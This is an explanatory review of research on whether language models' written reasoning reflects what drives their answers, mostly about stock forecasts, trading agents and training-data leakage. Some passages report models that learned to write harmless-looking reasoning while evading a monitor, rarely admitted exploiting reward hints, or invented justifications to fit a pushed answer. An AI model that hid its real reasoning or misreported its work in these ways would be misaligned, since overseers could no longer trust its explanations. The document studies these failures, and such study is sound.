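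Of the evidence in this research, the resulting text comes closest to showing a model form a rationale to fit a conclusion. In one case, the model's original reasoning about the footballer Lionel Messi was correct. After the researchers pushed the model towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the new answer. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

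However, the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have acted partly on that answer directly. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. On the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried, the probe had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict the final answer at each point in the reasoning by using a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by having another model read the text so far. On general-knowledge questions that mostly needed recall, the probe was already accurate near the start, long before the model reading the text could find an answer in it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

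Each model's score measured how differently the probe and the reader gained accuracy as the reasoning went on, and zero meant that the two improved in step. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions, where its written steps closely tracked its progress. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning was for show even on hard questions. Models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, which suggests that these changes reflected real uncertainty.

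Other work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on how early a model settles on its answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin, in which probes applied before any reasoning matched a second model that read the entire chain of thought at predicting whether the first model would use a planted hint. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites Scalena and colleagues, who found a sharp point within chains of thought after which further steps had no effect on the answer. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), which concerns models that can decline to act, a probe did no better than a text-only baseline for at least the first three quarters of the reasoning. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, then reached 0.976 at the end, so that model appears to have decided late.

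What a probe detects depends on where in the reasoning researchers apply it. A probe applied at the end may only pick up what the model has just written. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe applied in the middle may detect a candidate answer that the model is about to write down and might still reject. Probes applied before the reasoning starts largely avoid both problems, so the results of Cox and colleagues and of Mirtaheri and Belkin are more direct evidence of early decisions.

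### What causes the gap?

The best-supported explanation is that the model can reach the answer without the reasoning steps it writes out. Lanham and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues both found, using different models and methods, that reasoning has less effect on easier questions and in more capable models. Cox and colleagues suggest that a model gains little from working out again what it can already answer. That would explain the pattern, but they did not test it.

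Experiments have also shown that training can make a model's written reasoning differ from what it does. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, rewarded models for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the behaviour the monitor was supposed to catch. In Anthropic's 2025 study, models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These researchers changed the training and observed the result, so the evidence that training caused the difference is strong. How much this effect contributes to an ordinary stock rationale is unknown.

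Another proposed cause is that models calculate in parallel but write in sequence. Barez and colleagues report that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with a remembered pattern for adding numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues measured this mismatch directly, but only in one model doing one kind of sum. Barez and colleagues also suggest that no single line of text can capture such a process, but they present this as a hypothesis based mainly on evidence from smaller models.

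Kong and colleagues attribute the mismatch between a model's stated reasons and the basis of its answer to training on fluent text. Models learn to predict the next token, which rewards a consistent story over a faithful account of conflicting signals. They cite research in which models made neutral or negative text more positive when summarising it, but this shows that the problem exists, not what causes it. Next-token training cannot be the whole explanation, because all twelve of Young's models had it and their rates of acknowledging hints still differed by as much as 50 percentage points. Young thinks later training accounts for much of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, acknowledged hints 81.0% and 56.3% of the time, but they differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

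Financial text may add a problem specific to finance, because journalists write most market commentary after prices have moved and usually give a reason, even on ordinary days. A model trained on many such stories could learn to give a reason whenever it says a share fell, whether or not anyone knows why. This is plausible but still conjecture. Researchers could test it by training two models on the same text, with the market commentary removed for one, and comparing their rationales.

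More specifically, a model's stated reasons may come from word associations. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked small models how measures such as profit affect predictions of outcomes such as bankruptcy, then compared the replies with estimates of how those measures affected the models' predictions. The two often disagreed. The researchers suggest that the replies followed the names of the measures, as if "profit" meant "good". They propose testing this by replacing the names with neutral labels, but did not run the test.

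The researchers' prompt may have encouraged the error. It gave the model only the name of the measure, without any company's figures or the model's own prediction. The researchers also asked whether the effect was "positive" when the outcome was bankruptcy. An answer of "positive" for profit may have meant that profit is good for the company, but they counted it as a claim that profit makes bankruptcy more likely.

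How much a model can observe may also matter. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. The causes of success are mostly hidden in that task, and the models' choices worked more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When the models tuned the settings of a learning algorithm, where they could see more of what was happening, their explanations were right more often than their choices worked, by 30 points. Share prices are more like the compiler, since investors see the price move but rarely see the cause. However, two tasks cannot isolate the effect of observability, and Chacón Sartori does not claim that observability causes the reversal.

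### When the written steps do the work

On hard problems, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out the steps. In Cox and colleagues' logic task, Gemma 2 9B answered 65.4% of questions correctly without reasoning and 89.6% with it. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result when calculating later tokens.

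Levy and colleagues compare writing reasoning text to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. Your notes are all you have when the next interval begins, but they need not record every calculation, and you might use abbreviations that a visitor would misread. On this view, reasoning text holds the information needed to continue a calculation, but does not have to explain how the calculation works.

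They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is calculated from the ones before it. To calculate 42, a program first writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It uses all of these numbers, but the list doesn't explain the formula. The program could even add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would work just as well, but anyone who took the written numbers at face value would be wrong.

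Some evidence suggests that a private code in the wording of the reasoning is unlikely to have contributed much to accuracy, at least in older models. When Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning, accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every task. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering directly. So the benefit came from the ordinary content of the text. More recent models may differ, particularly if their training rewarded only the final answer and put no constraint on how the reasoning reads.

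Reasoning text can be faithful, so Levy and colleagues go too far in treating it as generally unfaithful. DeepSeek-R1's written progress on the science questions matched its internal progress almost exactly, and on algebra the text often determined the answer. Even Barez and colleagues, who argue against treating chains of thought as explanations, acknowledge the view that faithfulness varies and should be judged task by task.

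A single rationale can contain both kinds of reasoning. A model may well need to write down 1.22 and 1.04 before dividing them to find that the retailer holds 17% more inventory per dollar of revenue. Going from that figure to "buy" requires no such calculation, and the model could have already chosen "buy" because the company's name is familiar. Measuring how often this happens with shares requires tests on financial forecasts, because exam questions cannot show it.

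### The comparison with people

People also give reasons that played no part in their choices. Psychologists call this confabulation when the person sincerely believes the invented reason. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested did much the same when they favoured an answer because of its letter and then justified it by its content.

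The comparison fits best when a model writes its rationale after the answer, because the shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can change it. People also have memories that persist whether or not they write anything down, whereas a model has only the text. Some of the resemblance may come from models learning to explain from human writing. Claude's account of carrying the one, for example, could be a copy of a human explanation rather than a sign of a human-like failure of self-knowledge.

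A model's stated reasons are also easier to check than a shopper's, because researchers can run the model on the retailer's report a thousand times, changing one figure and keeping everything else the same, without earlier runs affecting later ones. A shopper who has already seen the stockings can't choose again as if for the first time.

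## Does the forecast change when the cited evidence changes?

A researcher can make a controlled change, such as reversing the retailer's revenue growth, and check whether the model still returns "buy". This changes the evidence and lets the model write its own reasoning about it, unlike the tests that damage a chain of thought. Researchers also use such edits to look for leakage in backtests. *Profit Mirage* (2025) does this by altering prices, market factors and news.

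### How the test works

The edit has to change the evidence everywhere it appears. If the retailer's report gives revenue in a headline and again in a table, changing only the table makes the report inconsistent, and the model may rely on the headline. The model should then read the edited report in a new conversation, because an earlier prediction in the same conversation can bias the next one, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out.

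A model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single comparison can mislead. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour in general, instead compares how often the behaviour occurs before and after an edit. It treats a claimed cause as real if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changes by at most 15. For example, revenue would count as a real cause if the model returned "buy" in 90 of 100 runs on the original report and 30 of 100 on a version with the revenue edited, but as a false one if the count fell only to 80.

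A small edit can also fail to reveal a real influence. If 4% growth and unchanged guidance were each enough for "buy", changing only one would leave the answer the same. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises earlier tests for varying one concept at a time, which misses such combinations, and for inserting random words, which often produces text unlike any real input. It compares similar real cases instead.

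The researcher also needs to know how the forecast should change. A fall in revenue should make "buy" less likely, but investors could reasonably disagree about whether it should turn "buy" into "sell". Any score for the test therefore depends on which answer its designers choose.

### Changing the news or the price history

*TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to shares and road traffic. It ran ten models on a benchmark of 4,856 records, 3,000 of them in finance. In a finance question, the model reads a news event and the share's recent prices, returns and trading volume. It then chooses one of four market responses (strong upward, weak upward, strong downward or weak downward) and explains its choice.

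The correct answers come from rules based on finance research, not from how each share price later moved. The event determines the expected direction, which is up for an analyst's upgrade and down for disappointing earnings, and the price history determines the strength. In one example, a company beats earnings forecasts after its share price has already risen 13%. The expected response is "weak upward" because investors may have priced in part of the good news.

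The questions in each pair differ by one controlled change. In about 300 finance pairs, the event stays the same and the price history changes, which changes only the strength of the expected response. In about 80 others, the history stays the same and the event changes. The model answers the two versions separately, without being told that they form a pair.

For each pair i, let B_i be 1 if the model gets both versions right, and 0 otherwise. Let C_i be 1 if at least one of its two explanations mentions the factor that changed, and 0 otherwise. For N pairs, Gong and colleagues define

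pair correctness = Σ B_i / N

citation rate = Σ C_i / N

claim-supported dependence rate = Σ C_i B_i / Σ C_i

The claim-supported dependence rate, or dependence rate, is the share of pairs in which both forecasts were right, counting only pairs in which the model cited the evidence that changed. The table shows the finance results.

| Model | Event cited | Dependence rate, event | Price history cited | Dependence rate, price history |
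|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 100.0% | 61.3% | 22.7% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 39.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.8% | 39.2% | 13.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.0% | 37.5% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 100.0% | 25.0% | 54.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.5% | 19.2% | 11.0% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 100.0% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 16.4% |
| GLM-5 | 100.0% | 16.2% | 53.3% | 16.2% |
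| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.2% | 14.3% | 16.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 5.0% | 38.0% | 3.5% |

The models cited the changed event in 96% to 100% of pairs, but got both forecasts right in only 5% to 61% of those pairs. They cited a changed price history less often, in 11% to 55% of pairs, and the dependence rate was 3.5% to 30%.

Seven of the models cited the event in every pair, so their dependence rate for events equals their pair correctness. That rate measures how well they forecast, but it cannot show whether dependence is more likely when a model cites the evidence. The price histories allow that comparison because the models cited them in only some pairs. The published rates imply that, across all ten models, both forecasts were right in about 13% of the pairs where the model cited the history and 6% of the pairs where it did not. Every model had a higher rate when it cited the history.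 A mention of the price history was therefore weak evidence that the forecasts depended on it, although the models may have been more likely to mention the history in pairs that were easier to get right.

Gong and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to three people who had not helped build the benchmark. On the price-history pairs, the people got both versions right 53.3% of the time, against 20.0% for the best model on the same pairs. The published figures fit a sample of only 20 such pairs, in which case the best model would have got four right. The gap is still large, and the people's results show that a reader can often work out the expected answers from the information given. But the people failed on almost half the pairs, so a failure doesn't by itself mean that the person or model invented a reason.

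### An upgrade that changed only the explanation

In one published case, MiniMax-M3 received a 30-day price history in which a share, indexed to 100 at the start, fell to 89.8, along with news that an analyst had downgraded the share to "Underperform". The model forecast a strong fall, which was the expected answer. Gong and colleagues then replaced the downgrade with an upgrade to 4.5 stars and kept the same prices. The model's explanation now described a positive upgrade, but its forecast was still "strong downward", when the expected answer was "strong upward". The model had cited the event, so C is 1, but only one of its two forecasts was right, so B is 0.

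The first rationale matches the news, but the model made the same forecast when given the opposite news, so the downgrade was not necessary for the first forecast. The falling price may have been enough to produce it, but changing only the news cannot confirm that.

The dependence rate counts any mention of the event as a claim that the event mattered. If the model had written that the upgrade was good news but the falling price outweighed it, its rationale could have been faithful, and the pair would still have counted against the model.

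### When a model gives the same answer twice

Low pair correctness could simply mean that the questions are hard. To allow for this, Gong and colleagues compare each model's pair correctness with the score expected from its accuracy on each version separately. If a model is right on 40% of the first versions and 40% of the second, and its errors are independent, it should get both right in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs.

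A model that ignores what changed between the two versions of a question can't get both right, because their correct answers always differ. Suppose a model answers "strong upward" to every question in 100 price-history pairs. Eighty pairs involve good news, and the correct answer is "strong upward" for one version and "weak upward" for the other. The "strong upward" version comes first in 40 of these pairs and second in the other 40. The remaining 20 pairs involve bad news, so the model gets both versions wrong. It answers 40% of the first versions and 40% of the second versions correctly, but its score for getting whole pairs right is 0%.

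All ten models scored below their predicted scores on the finance price-history pairs, by 6.3 to 16.4 percentage points. The 95% range for every model's difference was entirely below zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Qwen-Plus had the largest shortfall. It got 45.5% of the individual versions right, which predicts that it would get both versions right in about 21% of pairs, but it did so in only 4.3%. A model that took the direction from the event and guessed the strength at random would get 25% of these pairs right, more than any of the ten did. The most likely reason is that the models often gave the same answer to both versions. These results are good evidence that the models made little use of the price history when judging strength, including in many cases where they cited it.

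On the event pairs, by contrast, only GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 fell clearly below their predicted scores. The other eight models scored about as well as their separate accuracies predict, so their low dependence rates need another explanation.

### Right direction, wrong strength

One explanation is how the benchmark scores strength. Suppose the news changes from good to bad earnings, and the expected answer changes from "strong upward" to "strong downward". A model that outputs "weak upward" and then "weak downward" scores zero, even though its forecast changed direction with the news. The dependence rate therefore understates how much the forecasts depend on the event.

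The understatement could be large. A model that always followed the direction of the event but guessed its strength would be right on half the separate versions and 25% of pairs. Another model could reach the same scores by getting a quarter of the pairs fully right and a quarter fully wrong, and giving the same answer to both versions in the other half. MiniMax-M3, which got 25.0% of event pairs and 48.1% of separate versions right, could be either kind of model. The upgrade case shows that it didn't always follow the event, but one case can't show how often it failed to. Counting how often each model's forecast changed direction would settle this.

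The strength labels are also less certain than the direction labels. Gong and colleagues wrote a program that used only visible features of the events and prices. On the 1,444 questions it could handle, it matched the benchmark's direction label 99.79% of the time and its strength label 85.42% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would match the strength label in both versions of only about 73% of pairs.

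Actual share prices modestly support the strength labels. In the week or so after the news, shares with a "strong" label moved further in the expected direction than those with a "weak" label, by an average of 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points depending on the type of event. For disappointing earnings, the medians were almost the same. A model that disagrees with a strength label may therefore still have judged the market correctly.

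Models did much better when they were given two scenarios together and asked how the expected response differed. DeepSeek R1 got 83.3% of these comparisons right when the price history differed, but only 13.7% of the price-history pairs right when it answered the versions separately. Gong and colleagues conclude that models identify such differences without applying them. It may also be easier to rank two responses than to decide where "weak" ends and "strong" begins, so a model could correctly rank one rise above another and still label both "strong".

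A further experiment shows that the pair score can miss a change in how much a model depends on the event in a question. Gong and colleagues removed the event from finance questions and measured how much probability Qwen3.5-4B then gave to the expected answer. On average, this probability fell by about 7% of its original value. After extra training on ordinary forecasting questions, removing the event lowered it by about 25%, so the event had more influence than before. But the model still got 13.8% of event pairs right, the same percentage as before the training.

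### Delaying an agent's decisions

Other evidence suggests that models do use the information they receive. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a single fake article reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that opposed it. Trading agents, programs that let a model manage a portfolio, allow a different kind of test because researchers can follow their decisions from day to day.

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran 21 models as agents trading with simulated money for 50 trading days between August and October 2025. One set of portfolios held 15 US stocks and cash, and another held bets on ten questions on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract's price reflects the probability of an event. Each day the agents received prices, news and a record of their holdings.

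Yu and colleagues then recalculated the returns as if every portfolio had been up to 16 days out of date. If the agents had been choosing at random, a delay should have made no systematic difference. On Polymarket, delays lowered returns by about 2%. For shares, a two-day delay raised returns by a negligible 0.03%, though longer delays lowered them. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents respond to current market signals. The Polymarket result supports this, but the effect is small compared with the range of returns across individual models there, from −57.6% to 20.5%.

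They also had a language model label what each day's reasoning mentioned. News came up most often in both markets, followed by past prices and then current holdings. The Polymarket agents mentioned news more than the share agents did, and the share agents put more weight on price trends. These labels describe what the agents wrote. The delay test can't show whether the agents traded on the evidence they cited, because a delay makes the news, prices and holdings out of date together. An agent that cited the news but traded only on prices would also do worse with a delay.

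One Polymarket question, on whether Russia and Ukraine would agree to a ceasefire in 2025, comes closer to linking a reason with a decision. On October 13, most agents switched from "no" to "yes" after two headlines. In one, President Zelenskyy said the Gaza deal brought hope for Ukraine. The other reported that President Trump had shared intelligence to help Ukraine strike Russian energy targets. The simultaneous switch suggests that the headlines influenced the agents, although other information also changed that day. But neither headline was strong evidence of a ceasefire, and the market price barely moved. A rationale that cited them may have been faithful but still a poor reason for the bet.

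### Why returns are a poor test of dependence

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran agents using GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated trading over three past periods of the American market. The agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. Wang then reran them with no headlines, and again with other companies' headlines, keeping everything else the same.

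Neither removing the headlines nor replacing them with other companies' headlines had a measurable effect on returns. Without headlines, returns differed by −0.3 percentage points on average (95% range −3.4 to 2.7). With the wrong companies' headlines, they differed by −2.2 points (95% range −5.3 to 1.1). Individual decisions, measured by how the traded shares did over the next five days, did not get worse either.

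The agents' purchases suggest that they used the news they cited. Wang scored the news about each share from −1 to 1 for how favourable it was, and compared the scores with what the agents bought. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy shares with better news. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of a purchase by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.0%. But the scores had almost no relation to returns over the next five days (a correlation of 0.004), so the agents seem to have gained nothing from using the news.

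In *StockBench* (2025), agents' returns fell when researchers removed the news and fell further when they also removed company fundamentals, which suggests that the agents used both. But chance can also change returns substantially. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. An agent may also use evidence without its returns changing, if the evidence neither helps nor hurts its trades. A more direct test is to change the evidence and count how many decisions change.

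A system can also build its forecast from the evidence it cites. *TRACE* (2026) describes one that uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts joined by relations such as "acquired" or "partnered", to predict whether a share will rise or fall. It returns the chain of facts behind each forecast. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers deleted either the news source or a key relation from more of these chains, and it fell further when they deleted the news source. This is better evidence that forecasts depend on the cited facts than a mention in a rationale, although a fall in average accuracy doesn't show that every forecast relied on its chain.

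### True and false risk reports

An agent's reasoning may also start to sound more careful without its trades becoming more careful. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) studied this with five models that made 52 weekly decisions about an American share index, Bitcoin and Ethereum. A separate risk program cut or blocked positions that broke its limits. The next prompt included an accurate report of these interventions in one set of runs, a report in the same format but with false values in another, and no report in a third.

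Xue argues that false reports can make an agent sound aware of risk while breaking the link between its reasoning and its actions, and calls this "reasoning decoupling". The agents' decisions were more mixed. The table shows the total position each model proposed late in the year, before the risk program intervened. A value of 1 equals the whole portfolio.

| Model | True report | False report | No report |
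|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

Every model except Kimi K2.5 chose a smaller position with true reports than with no report. False reports also reduced the positions of Gemini, GLM-5 and Claude, but made no difference for GPT-5.5 and Kimi. Those two come closest to the pattern Xue describes. The evidence about their language is indirect, because Xue converted each week's written plan into a list of numbers and measured how much those numbers changed from week to week, rather than rating how cautious the plans sounded.

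Returns followed no common pattern. GPT-5.5, Kimi and Claude lost least with true reports, Gemini with false ones and GLM-5 with none.

In a second experiment, Xue gave three of the models reports of severe problems that had not happened. All three set smaller target positions than with true reports, by 0.035 for GPT-5.5, 0.100 for Claude and 0.135 for Gemini. Xue counts each reduction as misplaced trust in the report. For GPT-5.5 the difference may be due to chance, because its two published results with true reports, one from each experiment, differ by 0.038. The evidence is stronger for Claude and Gemini. If either had attributed its smaller position to the reported problems, that explanation would have been faithful even though the problems were fictitious.

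## If the cited evidence is not the basis of a forecast, what is?

A forecast that stays the same when its cited evidence changes must depend on something else. The model may have memorized what happened next, it may be biased towards some companies, or its forecast may be affected by material in the prompt that is irrelevant to the investment. Experiments have found all three influences, and a rationale can omit any of them.

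### Remembered outcomes

A model trained on text from 2024 has information about 2022 share prices in its training data. If a backtest uses the model to forecast those prices, the model may recall the answer and then cite the news in the prompt as its reason.

Models can recall a great deal of market history. *Profit Mirage* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 on 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on March 15, 2022. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices, where full marks required an answer within 1%, to 93% on how shares had reacted to events.

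The same researchers tested five published trading agents, all built on GPT-4o, on ten well-known American shares from that period. They rewrote or removed news events, replaced price histories with averages or random series, and changed indicators such as the price-to-earnings ratio. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

These percentages don't measure memory directly. Unlike the paired questions in TimeLitmus, the alterations did not always require a different answer. A sensible forecaster would not change a "buy" recommendation because one technical indicator moved. An agent that recommends almost every large technology company would also score high without remembering anything.

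The agents' returns point more clearly to memory. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in the middle of 2021, which GPT-4o's training data covered, and in the second half of 2024, after the data ended in October 2023. The market rose by 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second. Different shares may have risen in each period, though, which could explain some of the difference in returns.

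These rates are for GPT-4o, now an old model, and may not apply to its successors, but newer models have the same problem. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, found that a test can substantially overstate the ability of models with recent training data, such as GPT-5.4, unless it excludes questions that overlap with that data.

Better evidence comes from changing how much a model can draw on memory. *Profit Mirage* further trained two small models on market data from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one and from 55% to 77% for the other, while their accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. Conversely, Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, found prompts that bring out what a model remembers about a company and reduced the weight of those memories in its forecasts. Backtest returns fell by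 an average of 67.1% for the most affected of five small models. Returns in 2025, which the training data did not cover, changed little for the three larger ones.

Memory rarely accounts for all of a forecast, though. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before the headlines they score with versions also trained on later text. One model's scores were worth 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of return with the later text and 28.3 without it, or about 86% as much. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026), a trading system that was not given the companies' names still earned good returns for its risk in 2025, although it combined a language model with other trained components.

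A model may also have had access to an outcome without using it. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) compared forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed. Claude led GPT-5.5 by 0.010 on 93 trials whose outcomes only Claude could have seen in training, and by 0.237 on 43 trials whose outcomes neither model could have seen. If memory explained Claude's advantage, the lead should have been larger on the first group. However, the second group is small, so the large lead there may be partly luck. The study also found by other means that models recalled some outcomes.

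### Clean reasoning from a model that knows the answer

Researchers often try to prevent leakage by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The answers to 201 questions came before any model's training data ended, and the other 276 came after all the models' data ended. If the instruction had worked, the forecasts should have been about equally accurate on both sets.

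The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets.

Human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on the earlier and later questions, 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later ones were not much harder. The models' accuracy also dropped at different times, depending on when their training data ended. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two had similar scores on questions too recent for either model's training data.

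The models' forecasts benefited from later knowledge, but their chains of thought gave almost no sign of it. Another model checked the chains of thought for information from after January 2023 and found none in 98.8% of those from three reasoning models and 98.2% of those from six ordinary ones. The reasoning models nevertheless had the larger gap in Brier score, 0.097 against 0.067. The difference in pass rates is slight and matters less than how high both rates were.

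Li and colleagues suggest that training teaches reasoning models to reach remembered answers through acceptable reasoning, because it rewards them both for following instructions and for answering correctly. They did not test this explanation, and reasoning models may just remember more.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to estimate the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 1, 2024. It noted that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10% to 20% as a starting point, and answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. The model may have had good reason to go below its starting point, or it may have known the outcome. Its reasoning is consistent with both. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also warns that the absence of future facts in a chain of thought does not rule out leakage.

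The gap was smallest for business questions, at 0.010, and largest for geopolitics, at 0.111. Li and colleagues think heavy coverage makes it harder to keep knowledge of an event out of a model's forecast. If so, knowledge of the retailer's ordinary quarter should leak less than knowledge of a famous crash.

### Measuring how much of a rationale comes from the future

Some rationales contain later information. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measure how much of a forecast such information can account for. To do this, they first need to know how much each claim in the rationale matters.

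Deleting one claim at a time and checking whether the forecast changes is not enough to show how much each claim matters. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that a model can recover the right answer from its other steps after researchers alter an important one, so the test can miss a claim that matters. It can also give a claim too much credit. When two claims matter only together, deleting either one removes their whole effect, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that each should get half the credit.

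Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, handle both cases. Imagine giving the model the claims one at a time and recording how much each one moves the forecast. The size of each move may depend on which claims came earlier, so the Shapley value of a claim is its average effect over every possible order. For claim i out of n,

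φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S is any set of the other claims, |S| is the number of claims in it, and v(S) is how far the forecast moves from its starting point when the model sees only those claims. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the claims in S come before claim i. The values add up to the total effect of the rationale.

Next, Zhang and colleagues find the earliest date on which the public could have known each claim. A claim is leaked if that date is later than the date of the forecast. With L_i equal to 1 for a leaked claim and 0 otherwise,

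leaked share = Σ |φ_i| L_i / Σ |φ_i|

Suppose a model has to forecast the retailer's share price on the day of its quarterly report, and its rationale contains three claims:

- Revenue rose 4%.
- Management kept its guidance.
- A rival closed its stores the next day.

With no claims, the model gives a 50% chance that the shares will rise. The revenue claim alone raises this to 56%. The guidance claim alone leaves it at 50%, but the revenue and guidance claims together raise it to 62%. The claim about the rival always adds 24 percentage points, so all three give 86%.

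| Order of claims | Effect of revenue | Effect of guidance | Effect of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, guidance, rival | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Revenue, rival, guidance | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Guidance, revenue, rival | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Guidance, rival, revenue | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Rival, revenue, guidance | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Rival, guidance, revenue | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9 | 3 | 24 |

Only the claim about the rival comes from after the forecast date, so the leaked share is 24 / (9 + 3 + 24), or 67%. If each claim counted equally, the share would be 33%, because one of the three is leaked.

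The number of possible sets doubles with each additional claim, so a rationale with 20 claims has more than a million. Zhang and colleagues ran every set for rationales with up to eight claims, and for longer ones they estimated the values from a sample.

The claims have to be dated carefully because a model can misdate events. One question, dated September 1, 2018, was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for his tweet about buying out Tesla. Qwen3.5-35B wrote seven claims, four of them about a settlement with the regulator. The settlement came on September 29, but the model placed it in late August, so anyone who trusted the model's dates would have missed the leak. The leaked share was 46%, and the most influential claim was that Musk had to pay a $20 million fine.

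### Checking claims before the forecast

Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to 2,769 yes-or-no questions. For 1,942 of them, the outcome came before the training data of all three tested models ended, and for the other 827 it came after. They compared four methods. The simplest gave the model only the date to stop at. A second added claim supervision, in which a checker rejects leaked claims and the model answers again without them. A third instead added a web search limited to pages from before that date. TimeSPEC, their own system, combines search with supervision and uses further searches to check the claims' dates.

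They also gave Qwen3.5-35B a harder test. The model had to rank five companies from the same sector by their share returns from December 2019 to June 2020, using only what was public on December 1, 2019, before the world knew about COVID-19. A ranking score of 1 is perfect, and random rankings average 0.5. The first three columns of figures give the leaked share on the 1,942 older questions.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Leaked share, stock ranking | Ranking score |
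|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 26.0% | 0.704 |
| With supervision | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 10.3% | 0.602 |
| With search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 73.3% | 0.724 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.2% | 0.613 |

Search increased leakage despite its date limit, because websites give unreliable dates and edit old pages. On the 827 later questions, which the models could not have remembered, search raised the leaked share from below 1% to 17–19%. Adding supervision to search cut the leaked share on the older questions by 83–89%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

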